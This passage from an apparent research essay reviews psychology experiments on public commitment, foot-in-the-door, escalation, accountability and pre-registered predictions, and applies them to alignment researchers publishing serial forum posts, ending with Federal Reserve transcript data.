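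Kingsuwankul and colleagues conclude that oath-takers answer to an "internal judge" and avoid creating proof that they have broken their word. This is plausible, but the figures for liars compare groups that were not formed at random. About 91% of advisers lied without an oath and 60% with a private one, so the people who lied despite the oath may have differed from those it deterred. The increase in truthful advisers doesn't have this problem because it is calculated from everyone in each condition.

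On the prediction table, this result counts against impression management unless participants were responding to an imagined audience. As Tetlock and Manstead's doubts suggest, that is hard to rule out, because someone who cannot bear to see themselves as a liar will behave the same way as someone who pictures a disapproving parent. The experiment does show that much of the pressure may remain when the real audience is removed.

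The oath governed what advisers said, and they knew the number of stars all along, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about beliefs. Keeping the promise also made their reports more accurate, whereas a researcher who feels bound by an old post is under pressure to be less accurate. If an author had promised readers to say promptly when their confidence fell, keeping that promise could even conflict with standing by an old post.

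### What an anonymous question can fix

Suppose the researcher whose confidence should have dropped from 70% to 37% still writes public posts as if it were 70%. A colleague runs an anonymous poll of people working on the agenda, and the researcher enters 40%. Anonymity helps in this case because the poll gives readers a better estimate than the posts do. It might also show other authors that they are not alone in their doubts and make it easier for someone to be the first to voice them publicly.

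If the researcher enters 65% instead, hiding their name has made little difference. They may have convinced themselves that the result matters less than it does, they may see the agenda as part of who they are, or they may feel responsible for the students who followed them. In any of these cases, they would need a reason to look at the result again, such as an exercise in which they argue that the agenda has failed, or a colleague with no stake in the agenda who goes through the experiment with them.

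## Successive small steps: foot-in-the-door, escalation and the series of posts

Most of the experiments described so far had people take a position once. An author who publishes an agenda in instalments makes a serialized argument, defending one position in successive public posts that each build on the earlier ones. By the tenth post, the author may be defending a claim that would have seemed reckless in the first. Psychologists have studied two somewhat similar situations. In one, people who have agreed to a small request receive a larger one. In the other, people decide whether to put more money into a choice that is going badly.

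### Household soap and an ugly sign

The foot-in-the-door effect is the tendency for people who agree to a small request to become more likely to agree to a larger one. The classic evidence is a pair of experiments that Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966 in *Compliance without pressure*. Many people know the paper only from textbooks, but a psychology teacher's close reading, Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, found that it differs from the usual account.

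In the first experiment, a caller claiming to represent a consumers' group telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, picked at random from the directory. He asked one group to answer a few questions about their household soaps, and went through the questions with those who agreed. He made the same request of a second group but, once they agreed, said he was only lining people up for the survey and asked no questions. He told a third group about the organisation and its survey but made no request. Three days later, all three groups received the large request, to let five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify the household's products. A fourth group received only this request.

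| First call | Agreed to the two-hour visit |
|---|---|
| Answered questions about soap | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer, but heard no questions | 33.3% |
| Heard about the survey, with no request | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

These percentages imply groups of 36. If the first call had no effect, a gap as large as the one between the top and bottom rows would arise less than 2% of the time. The evidence that answering the questions did more than agreeing to answer them is much weaker, since a gap as large as the one between those two groups would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

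Freedman and Fraser counted everyone they had called, including the third or so who refused to answer questions about soap. None of these women later agreed to the visit, so about 79% of those who did answer agreed to it. This figure isn't comparable with the 22% in the bottom row, because that group still includes the sort of people who refuse surveys. If those people would have refused the visit anyway, the fair comparison is with about 33%.

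In the famous second experiment, researchers went to homes in several neighbourhoods and asked residents either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition to California's senators. Each came in two versions, one about safe driving and one about keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know what anyone had been asked before, asked residents for permission to put up a huge, badly lettered sign about safe driving. It would stand in the front yard for seven to ten days and hide most of the house.

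Of the residents whom the first researchers had asked to display the small sign about driving, 76% agreed to the second request, compared with about 47% in each of the other three groups. The baseline, among residents whom nobody had approached before, was "fewer than 20%".

Some accounts add that nearly everyone had agreed to the small request. Macmillan Learning could not find this in the paper, which reports only that agreement did not differ much between the groups. The 76% covers everyone who was asked to display the small sign, whether or not they did so. Because Freedman and Fraser did not filter out uncooperative people, the figure is better evidence that asking had an effect, but it does not show how much of the effect depended on people saying yes.

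The experiment was also small, with 112 people in five groups. Freedman and Fraser assigned whole blocks of houses to each condition. Because neighbours tend to resemble and talk to one another, the results are less informative than they would have been with 112 unconnected people.

These figures give little evidence that beliefs changed. If signing a petition for safer driving had made people care more about road safety, it should have raised agreement to the driving sign more than a petition about the landscape did, but the two petitions worked equally well. Agreement was higher when the first request shared both the cause and the kind of task with the second than when it shared only one. That could reflect a stronger attachment to the cause, or a second sign may just have seemed like more of the same. Nobody asked the residents what they thought about driving, and presumably few of them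 had ever opposed safe driving.

### How large the effect usually is

Later experimenters found much smaller effects. The gap between 76% and the baseline is equivalent to a correlation of nearly 0.6, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average correlations in meta-analyses from the 1980s were roughly 0.1 to 0.2. In the first of these, published in 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues found that almost half of the experiments had produced no effect or one in the wrong direction.

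The effect also replicated poorly when Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine, with the request to inspect household products. In 2003, the smaller first request increased agreement in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013, it made no significant difference in either country. They note that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's.

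Agreement to the request itself fell over the same period, which makes the later result harder to interpret. Few people today would let half a dozen unknown men search their cupboards after a phone call. If almost everyone refuses, any effect of a first request is hard to detect. A more ordinary second request would be a better test. Neither of the 1966 experiments seems to have had a preregistered replication.

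### Why it works when it works

Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who have done a small favour come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. This idea is close to Bem's self-perception theory, and it would explain why signing a petition about scenery made people more willing to display a sign about driving.

Dolinski (2009) pointed out that the explanation assumes people receive no other requests between the psychologists' two. In two studies, Dolinski showed that people normally receive several requests a day and turn some of them down. Over the two weeks between the small sign and the large one, a resident would have agreed to and refused dozens of things. It is not obvious why the first request should have shaped their self-image more than all of those.

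The petition about California's beauty affected how people responded to a request about driving. This is evidence against one possible defence of self-perception, which is that people draw conclusions about themselves only within a particular area of life, so refusing to lend a neighbour a ladder doesn't affect how public-spirited they feel.

The objection applies less to authors. Someone who has published six posts in favour of one agenda has a concentrated record on that subject, and probably hasn't published six against it in the same period. If self-perception can work through small acts, it should work better through writing a series of posts than through signing a petition.

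In a 1999 review, Jerry Burger concluded that several processes operate at once, and that some of them reduce compliance. Besides self-perception, he listed the wish to be consistent, conformity, and reactance, which is the urge to resist when somebody seems to be pushing. On this view, whether a first request helps depends on whether the processes that increase compliance outweigh those that reduce it. Carrying out the small request tends to help more than merely agreeing to it, and learning that most other people refuse can cancel the effect.

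The foot-in-the-door effect can also reverse. Tanya Chartrand, Susan Pinckert and Burger reported in the same year that people were less likely to agree to the second request when the same person made it straight after the first. They may have felt they had already done their share, or that the person was taking advantage of them. In the experiment with the large sign, a different person made the second request two weeks later.

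### Adding money to a failing choice

In foot-in-the-door experiments, the first step usually goes well enough, but a researcher who has argued for an agenda may have to decide what to do after the agenda goes badly. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, studied this kind of decision with 240 students who played a company's finance executive. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while the others read that a previous executive had made the choice. All the students then learned how the chosen division had performed over the next five years, and split a further $20 million between the two divisions.

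Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the funded division between $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, meaning that people put more into their own failing choice, hoping to show that it was sensible. Researchers call this pattern escalation of commitment.

Students' starting opinions could explain part of the gap in Staw's data, but they don't seem to explain all of it. Students who chose a division presumably thought it the better one, while many of those who inherited a choice would have picked the other, and that difference of opinion could outlast the bad news. But then the students who had chosen should also have given noticeably more after good news, and they gave only slightly more than the others.

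The more serious doubt is whether the gap is real. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for Staw's result. Another attempt to replicate Staw, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), had mixed results. A third, Białek and colleagues' *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), tested 365 people and found no sign of escalation. Participants invested more in projects that looked more promising, as a sensible investor would.

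People may escalate more when the money is real. Most experiments on escalation use imaginary companies, and someone who loses a fictional $10 million has little to justify. In 1998, Kirby and Davis had participants try to solve anagrams with a strategy that wasn't working, and those who had picked the strategy themselves put more money into continuing with it. But one such experiment doesn't outweigh three unconvincing replications. Being responsible for a choice may lead people to put more into it when it fails, but the evidence is too weak to rely on.

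### Justifying a choice to oneself

In Staw's experiment, the students who made the first choice also had to justify it. Bobocel and Meyer (1994), in *Escalating Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, thought the justification might matter more than the choice. People who have explained a decision to someone may stick to it to avoid looking foolish, or because they privately need to feel sensible, and Staw's design couldn't separate these motives. Bobocel and Meyer therefore compared people who only made a choice with people who also justified it, either publicly or privately.

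People escalated when they had both made a choice and justified it, but not when they had only made the choice. Whether the justification was public or private made no significant difference. This fits the results with the lines, where students held out about as well after writing on unsigned sheets as on signed ones. It also fits the debaters, whose views had shifted before they spoke in public.

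Of the escalation studies, this one is the most directly relevant to authors, because a post in favour of an agenda is largely a justification for choosing it. If the result holds, an author who writes the same justification in a notebook runs a similar risk, while one who chooses an agenda and starts work without writing out the reasons runs less. This is odd, because writing out the reasons for a decision is usually good advice.

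This finding comes from a single laboratory experiment, and publicity may still add an effect large enough to matter even though the difference wasn't significant. Bobocel and Meyer wrote only that justification "may be necessary". As with the essay writers, some people may also have found good reasons for their choice.

### How well a series of posts fits

| | Foot-in-the-door | Escalation | Series of posts |
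|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Answering questions or displaying a small sign | Choosing a division to fund | Publishing the first post |
| Next step | Agreeing to something much bigger | Dividing a second budget | Publishing a post that relies on the first |
| Who asks for it | A stranger | The experimenter | Usually the author, sometimes readers or a funder |
| Cost of the next step | A lost afternoon or an ugly front yard | Imaginary money | Weeks of work and some reputation |
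| News between the steps | None | One report on performance | Comments, objections and new results |
| What the experimenters measured | Agreement | Spending | No experiment yet |

A series of posts usually lacks the requester found in foot-in-the-door experiments. The second request is hard to refuse partly because someone is standing on the doorstep, but an author can end a series by not writing the next post, without refusing anyone. The pressure is closer to that in the experiments when a grant pays for the series or readers keep asking for the next part. Even then, the same people are asking each time, which reduced compliance when there was no delay between requests.

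The size of the steps differs too. Freedman and Fraser went straight from a three-inch sign to one that hid the house. Posts in a series usually take similar amounts of work, and later ones may take less because the author has already defined the terms and found the examples. But the claim gets stronger, and more published work depends on it. An author who planned the whole series in advance also knew where it would end before writing the first post, so they weren't led there gradually.

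A bigger problem is that none of these experiments measured belief. The claim that small acts change convictions, which forum readers know from the LessWrong post "Cached Selves", therefore has to rest mainly on other evidence, such as the essay and debate experiments.

A researcher can have good reason to continue with an agenda after losing confidence in it. Suppose that success would be worth as much to the field as 20 months of the researcher's other work, and that the agenda takes 10 months. At the start, it is worth pursuing only if the chance of success is above 50%. After eight months, only two months of work remain, so it is worth finishing if the chance is above 10%. A researcher whose confidence has correctly dropped from 70% to 37% by then should finish the project, even though they would advise a newcomer against starting the same one.

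The calculation only works if the two months are an honest estimate. People who run over schedule can keep believing they are two months from finishing, and each extension then seems justified on its own. A researcher could guard against this by comparing the estimate with the one they gave four months earlier.

A serial author also receives objections between posts. The residents received no reasons for or against safe driving between the small sign and the large one. Staw's students received one batch of news and had nobody to discuss it with. An author who posts monthly may have read fifty comments by the fifth post, and some will have found real mistakes. This could make the author's final view better than that of someone who published the whole argument at once, even if the serial author also feels more committed to it.

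How much the comments help probably depends on who is still reading. People who thought the first post was mistaken have little reason to read a sixth that takes it for granted. The later comments would then come mostly from people who accept the premises, and would concern details. An author could easily take the growing agreement as a sign that the argument had become stronger, when the critics had just stopped reading. Nobody seems to have measured this on the alignment forums. Comparing the commenters on the first and last posts of a long series would be a reasonable start.

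### Ten claims at 90%

There is a further danger in building an argument step by step, and it would exist even if every experiment on commitment had failed to replicate. Suppose that an agenda depends on ten claims and an author defends one in each post. The first might be that advanced AI systems will have stable goals, the second that these goals leave a recognisable trace inside the system, and so on up to the tenth, that the agenda will produce a usable tool. The author thinks each claim is 90% likely, given that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all ten are true is

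P(all ten) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × … × P(tenth, given the first nine) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The chance that everything so far is true is 73% after three posts, 59% after five, and slightly below 50% after seven, even though the author has never defended a claim that looked doubtful.

Now suppose the author treats each claim as settled once it is posted. They open the tenth post with a link to the previous nine and argue from there, and the conclusion feels 90% likely because the last step is. The author has overrated the agenda by 55 percentage points. To be 90% sure of all ten claims, they would need to be about 99% sure of each.

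This doesn't require the claims to be independent, because each 90% already takes the earlier claims as given. If the author instead judged each claim separately, the chance that all ten are true could be anywhere from zero, if each claim fails in a different tenth of cases, to 90%, if they are all true or all false together. Readers therefore can't work out how likely the ten claims are to all be true if the author says only that every step is "about 90%".

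Some agendas can also succeed even if one of their claims is false. If the tool has a 30% chance of working when at least one of the ten is false, its overall chance is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.3, or about 54%, which is well above 35% but still far below 90%. If each post in a series instead gives a separate reason for the same conclusion, each new post can justifiably raise the author's confidence.

Treating posts as settled also makes the author slow to respond to new evidence. Suppose a critic finds a serious flaw in the third post, and the author agrees that its claim is now only 50% likely. If the other steps are unaffected, the chance that all ten hold falls from 35% to 19%. An author who has kept track of the whole chain will see that the agenda's prospects have nearly halved. One who thinks of the third claim as background may correct the post and thank the critic, and so appear to readers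 to take criticism well, but remain as confident in the conclusion as before.

Mathematicians can safely build on earlier results in the same way, because a proof that uses ten proved lemmas is as secure as the lemmas. Researchers with mathematical training may carry this habit over to arguments whose steps are only probable. It is reasonable to treat a claim as settled after a decisive experiment has confirmed it, but not because it was published or got a lot of karma. If decisive experiments confirmed the first five claims, the chance that every claim in the chain is true would be 59%.

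People can make this error without an audience or a wish to be consistent. In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel let people bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 48%. They had published nothing and had no earlier choice to defend. They apparently started from the 90% chance of drawing red once and didn't lower their estimate enough for seven draws.

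A researcher who works alone could therefore write ten plausible steps in a notebook and become as overconfident as one who posts them. The solitary researcher might even do worse, because a stranger who reads the tenth post has no attachment to the first nine and may ask how likely the whole chain is. Publication could still make the error harder to undo. Any author who gives up the third claim has to revise the seven that follow, but on a forum the corrections are public and readers have already built on the posts.

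A colleague could look for the arithmetical error by asking the author for the probability of each step and of the conclusion, then checking whether the numbers are consistent. If they aren't, showing the author the multiplication may be enough to correct the error. If the author accepts the arithmetic but then raises the estimates for the individual steps until they support the original conclusion again, commitment could be the cause. But someone with good independent reasons to trust the conclusion might sensibly do the same.

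## Accountability experiments: facing critics before or after taking a position

Accountability means expecting to have to justify one's views to somebody. An author who publishes a series of posts is accountable to readers throughout, but the effect could change once the author has taken a position. Before then, expecting criticism could make the author more careful, since they can still look for the weak points in each option and pick one that will survive criticism. After several posts in favour of one option, preparing replies to critics is easier than giving the option up, so the same readers could make the author more stubborn.

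The psychologist Philip Tetlock based his social contingency model on the assumption that people avoid hard thinking when they can. If they know what an audience believes and have not yet taken a position, they shift toward the audience's view. If they don't know what the audience believes, no answer is safe, so they try to anticipate objections from every side, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. Once they have taken a position, they spend most of their effort justifying it, which he calls defensive bolstering.

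### Four policies and an unseen listener

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested all three predictions on 325 people. The topics were affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. The experimenters promised one group anonymity and said researchers at another institution would analyse the answers. The other three groups expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Of these three, one group knew nothing about that participant's views, one expected a consistent liberal, and one expected a consistent conservative.

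Participants rated each policy on scales such as foolish to wise. They also had five minutes to list their thoughts about each issue. Half wrote the list before giving any ratings and half afterwards. Those who expected a conversation knew that the other person would see their ratings, but the experimenters described the lists as confidential. The ratings were therefore the commitment, and the lists recorded how people were thinking before or after they made it.

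Two scorers graded the lists from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity", which measures how many sides of an issue a person sees and how well they connect them. A participant who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. One who found some crimes disgusting enough to deserve death, but also worried about executing the innocent, scored 3. To score 5, a participant had to relate such considerations to each other, for example by supporting execution only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was beyond doubt. Nobody scored 7. When the scorers disagreed, the study used the grade from the one who did not know the hypotheses or which group had written each list.

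To measure one-sidedness, two judges who also knew neither counted the liberal, conservative and neutral thoughts in each list:

one-sidedness = the larger of the liberal and conservative counts / all thoughts

Someone who listed four liberal thoughts and one conservative thought would score 0.8, and someone who listed only liberal thoughts would score 1.

| Expected listener | Complexity, list written before rating | Complexity, list written after rating | One-sidedness, before | One-sidedness, after |
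|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Expecting to face a stranger with unknown views raised complexity scores by half a point among people who had not yet rated the policies, and lowered them by a quarter of a point among those who had. These differences are roughly 0.9 and 0.8 standard deviations, calculated from the published statistics, which is large for social psychology and very unlikely to be due to chance. But even the highest-scoring group averaged only 2.05, well below the 3 given for noticing two sides of an issue.

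Among anonymous participants, taking a position first made no difference, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected a private commitment to narrow people's thinking a little. But in Bobocel and Meyer's escalation experiment, private justifications seemed to commit people about as much as public ones. Both results could be right, because Tetlock's participants took their position by ticking a scale, which is different from giving a justification.

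People who wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies adjusted their ratings to the listener, while those who rated the policies immediately hardly adjusted at all. This also surprised the experimenters, who had thought of agreeing with the listener as a quick, almost automatic response. On a scale where 7 is most liberal, the people who wrote first averaged 5.49 for a liberal listener, 4.37 for a conservative one, and 4.80 when anonymous. They had apparently imagined the listener's point of view and then partly adopted it. Time to think before committing made people more self-critical if they didn't know whom they would meet, but more likely to agree with the listener if they did.

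### What the lists can show

Everyone in this experiment who expected a conversation knew about it before rating anything. The experimenters varied only whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after committing themselves. The experiment is often taken to show that it matters whether people learn about their critics before or after making up their minds, but it didn't test that.

People who wrote afterwards also had a good reason to be one-sided. They were about to discuss their ratings with someone who would have those ratings in hand, so it made sense to prepare by listing supporting arguments. Some of them may have remained just as aware of the opposing arguments without writing them down.

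Participants also received no new evidence, so the experiment measured how they thought but not how far they would revise their views. The group that thought most self-critically ended up with about the same average opinion as the anonymous group (4.68 compared with 4.80), although individuals may have moved in opposite directions. Complex thinking is also not always better, because a one-sided list is accurate when the evidence for a claim is overwhelming.

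An earlier experiment of Tetlock's, from 1983, comes closer to belief revision. Participants judged the evidence in a murder trial, a task in which first impressions tend to count for too much. Those who were accountable paid more attention to all the evidence and were readier to change a first impression when later evidence contradicted it. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, this was true only of people who knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence. Those who found out afterwards had presumably taken in the evidence carelessly and could not go back over it. This problem is different from defensiveness, since it would also affect someone who had not committed to any view.

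### The conditions for a useful audience

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and asked when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference, and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that it is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn about it before forming an opinion and when the audience

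- has views that they don't know,
- cares about accuracy,
- cares about how they reached their conclusion more than about which conclusion it is,
- is reasonably well informed, and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

When one of these conditions is missing, people can often avoid thinking carefully. They can agree with an audience whose views they know, or bluff one that is poorly informed. If they think the audience has no business asking, they may repeat their view more forcefully or stop engaging. The conditions are seldom all met, and Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

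*Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* summarises the research as finding that accountability helps with biases that come from overlooking relevant information or not attending to one's own reasoning. The debaters made this kind of mistake when they failed to allow for having prepared only one side, so a good audience might have helped them. But even a good audience could not have supplied facts that nobody in the room knew.

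### How well the conditions have held up

The general case for accountability is fairly strong. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review of 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, found many desirable effects on individual decisions. The evidence for the separate conditions is more mixed.

The finding that has held up best is that people shift toward an audience's views when they know what those views are. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 people rated job performance and expected a supervisor to review their ratings. Knowing the supervisor's opinion made the ratings less accurate. People who didn't know it did not think in more complex ways, although Tetlock's theory predicts that they would. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement.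 Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information.

The advantage of judging people on their reasoning is less certain. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite experiments in which people who had to explain their reasoning gave better-calibrated probabilities, and put less into failing investments, than people who had to answer for results. But they point out that participants who had to explain their reasoning usually didn't know what the evaluator considered good reasoning, whereas those who answered for results often knew the standard. The benefit may therefore have come from not knowing what the evaluator wanted. In an organisation where everyone knows the approved procedure, people can satisfy the evaluator by following it, even if it is bad.

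The effect of accountability also depends on the type of problem. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* reports three studies in which people combined several clues into a judgment. Having to explain their reasoning, rather than answer for the result, helped them on simpler tasks, where they could weigh each clue separately, but not on more complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Judging a research agenda is usually one of the more complex tasks. For instance, a good result on a small AI model means much more if there is reason to think that large models work the same way.

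The most discouraging recent evidence comes from Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*. People tend to think better of a wrongdoer when the wrongdoing benefits them. Across three preregistered studies with 2,239 participants, asking people to justify their judgments did not reduce this bias. But these were online studies in which participants typed their justifications into a text box instead of facing a knowledgeable critic, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that accountability may do little without outside scrutiny or consequences.

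The researchers had more success in a separate study, where the bias disappeared when they explained it to participants beforehand. But the explanation also told participants to judge people by whether they had broken a norm, so participants knew which answer the experimenters considered correct.

Accountability can also make people too responsive. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list evidence that it makes people take contrary evidence more seriously, but also that it makes them more easily distracted by barely relevant information. Even people who answer to nobody overreact to weak evidence, as the experiment with decks of cards showed. An author who feels obliged to concede something to every commenter could change their view too much in response to trivial objections and too little in response to the important one.

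### Writing down a prediction first

In most of the experiments so far, committing early made people less responsive to what came later. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, tested whether some early commitments have the opposite effect. After seeing a result, people tend to think they expected it all along (hindsight bias), and they tend to find fault with evidence they dislike. Both should be harder for someone who wrote down beforehand what they expected or how good they thought the test was.

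In the first two experiments, participants tried to solve difficult anagrams. Some predicted their scores beforehand, and others reported afterwards what they would have predicted. The predictions made beforehand were further from the actual scores, and the people who made them changed their opinion of their verbal ability more.

Suppose someone expects to solve 12 anagrams and solves 5. If they wrote down their prediction, they have to explain a shortfall of 7. Otherwise, they may decide that they had expected about 6 and learn almost nothing new about themselves from the result.

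In Ebersole's data, the effect seemed to come from the larger gap between prediction and outcome. The data did not support another possible explanation, that people had misremembered how they first rated their verbal ability. The effect was strongest among people who tested their predictions directly. How much people updated was also related to how valid they thought the task was, which suggests that people who dislike their score can dismiss it by deciding that anagrams don't measure verbal ability.

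In the last experiment, participants evaluated new scientific studies, and some committed to an evaluation before they knew the results. These participants' initial beliefs no longer predicted how good they thought the studies were, and they updated their beliefs more.

The people who had predicted their scores may have changed their minds too much, since one set of anagrams is weak evidence about verbal ability. The last experiment is more persuasive evidence that greater updating was an improvement, because a study's methods are the same whatever it finds. Even there, earlier beliefs can be a legitimate reason for doubt, since a very surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a mistake. The experiments also don't show what effect an audience would have, because Ebersole compared early commitments with later ones, not public with private ones.

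### Committing to a conclusion or to a test

Participants in two studies wrote down a number before receiving new information. Falk and Zimmermann's participants, who estimated how many peas were in a bowl, became less responsive to that information, while Ebersole's, who predicted how many anagrams they would solve, became more responsive.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups had different options afterward. The people looking at peas answered the same question again, so they could be consistent by repeating their first number. The people solving anagrams learned their own score, so they could not repeat a prediction they had just seen was wrong, and having it in writing made the error obvious.

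A researcher who writes "this agenda will work" can stay consistent only by continuing to say so, which makes it harder to change their mind. The wish to be consistent is useful if they instead write "if the experiment fails, I will lower my confidence to 37%," because a failure then requires them to revise their view to keep their word.

To commit to a test, a researcher has to say in advance how likely each result is if their agenda will succeed and if it will fail. For example, a researcher who starts out 70% confident that the agenda will succeed might give a bad result a 20% chance if it will succeed and an 80% chance if it will fail.

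| Result | Chance of this result | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% | 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 90% |
| Bad | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% | 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37% |

The researcher's confidence after a good result and after a bad one, weighted by the chance of each, must average out to the 70% they started with. They can use this to catch a bias before the experiment begins. If they expect to rise to 90% after a good result but fall only to 65% after a bad one, the average is about 80%, so either they should already be at 80% or they are planning to discount bad news.

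A determined advocate can still avoid revising their view by choosing a test that the agenda would pass even if it were wrong, or by deciding afterwards that a bug ruined the experiment. Sometimes there really is a bug, so a commitment with no exceptions would be foolish. The researcher can make excuses harder by listing beforehand the faults that would invalidate the experiment and checking for them whatever the result, since people seldom look for bugs in a result they like.

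Making the commitment public may strengthen it. In the experiment with oaths, advisers were far more likely to stay truthful throughout when the investor knew about their promise. They had promised to report honestly, though, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on promises to revise a belief. If the finding carries over, revision would be harder when the audience knows only the author's conclusion and easier when it also knows the test.

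### A forum where the votes are visible

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum meet some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions well. Many readers are well informed, and the sites exist partly to improve people's reasoning. A research agenda may take years to succeed or fail, so readers mostly have to judge the author's reasoning process rather than the outcome.

These readers also have recognisable preferences about how authors reason. An author can learn that they like explicit probabilities and a section answering objections, and can supply both without taking the objections seriously. Patil and colleagues describe this danger in organisations with well-known norms.

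The condition that the audience's views are unknown fits worst. Anyone who has posted for a few years knows roughly what the regulars think, and can see from karma within hours how readers received a post. Tetlock's results suggest that an author who has not yet taken a position will lean toward the popular view, possibly without noticing. Disagreement among readers offers some protection, because no position pleases them all.

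Authors who hold unpopular views may benefit more from their audience. Among people who expected a liberal listener, those with more conservative opinions wrote somewhat more complex lists. Liberals who expected a conservative listener did not show this pattern, which Tetlock and colleagues attributed to the generally liberal mood among participants. Disagreeing with everyone nearby may prompt more self-criticism than disagreeing with one person. The relationship was weak and opinions were not randomly assigned, but it suggests that a researcher with a popular agenda gets less help from readers than one would expect from the number of comments.

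An author usually knows before writing the first post that readers will respond, but may have settled on the agenda months earlier. Everything the author later writes about that post's main claim comes after the commitment. Facing critics beforehand can still improve a later post on a question the author has not yet answered. Alignment researchers disagree about how early to show critics unfinished work.

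Critics' tone also matters. Patil and colleagues note that a small change of wording, such as from "help us to understand why you see things as you do" to "defend your views", can make a friendly inquiry accusatory. A commenter who opens with an accusation gives the author a reason to dismiss the criticism as illegitimate.

An author could improve on most of this by posting an experiment's design, with the probabilities, before running it. Readers would then have to judge whether the test is fair before knowing whom the result will favour. This would commit critics too, since a reader who accepted the design couldn't easily dismiss it once the agenda had passed the test. It would be hard to get anyone to comment, though, because an experiment without a result is much less interesting to read about.

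## Experts, committees and believers who had spoken on the record

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or volunteers who lost little by changing their minds. Alignment researchers know their subject far better than those participants knew theirs, and may have built a career around it. Some evidence covers people in that position, including central bankers and working scientists. Its main weakness is that researchers could seldom choose at random who spoke in public, so it is harder to tell how much difference publicity made.

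### Madison's closed doors

The convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret, and people often cite James Madison, one of its leading members, for the view that it could not have succeeded otherwise. Jared Sparks, a historian who visited Madison, recorded the remark in his *Journal*, in an entry headed 19 April 1830, 43 years after the convention.

Madison thought the Constitutional Convention would never have adopted a constitution if its debates had been public. As Sparks paraphrased him, delegates who had committed themselves publicly at the start would later have felt they had to hold their ground to be consistent. Because they met in secret, "no man felt himself obliged to retain his opinions" once he stopped believing them.

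Madison had attended the debates and taken detailed notes, so he was well placed to see delegates change their minds. But he had no public convention to compare with the secret one, and he was recalling the events at 79. The same journal contains two of his stories about how badly other delegates had misremembered events. In one, Alexander Hamilton denied having proposed that presidents serve for life and cited as proof a plan he had given Madison, but that plan let them serve indefinitely during good behaviour.

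Madison also praised the delegates' "yielding and accommodating spirit", but a delegate can give up a demand in exchange for something else without changing his mind about it. Delegates had to agree on one text, whereas researchers with rival agendas can each continue with their own.

### The transcripts at the Federal Reserve

Two centuries later, the US central bank provided something closer to an experiment. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, has 19 members when every seat is filled, 12 of whom vote at any one meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the bank to be more open, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The bank soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish new ones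 too, with a five-year delay.

Economists can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said when they expected publication. Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, had opposed the change. He predicted that members would arrive with positions their colleagues could not alter, according to *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007).

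Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, made the first such comparison, using meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and the committee voted. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud, even when the analysis accounted for economic conditions and the bank's inflation forecasts.

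In a summary of this work, Meade and Stasavage cite Madison for the idea that publicity makes people reluctant to say what they think. In Sparks's record, the danger is that people will say what they think and then refuse to change their position. The fall in spoken disagreement supports the first idea but is little evidence for or against the second.

Swank and colleagues published counts that help with both. They left out 1993 and included only voting members.

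| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on Greenspan's proposal | 325 | 320 |
| Spoke against the proposal | 48 | 27 |
| Spoke against it, then voted for it | 27 | 16 |
| Dissented in the official vote | 35 | 13 |

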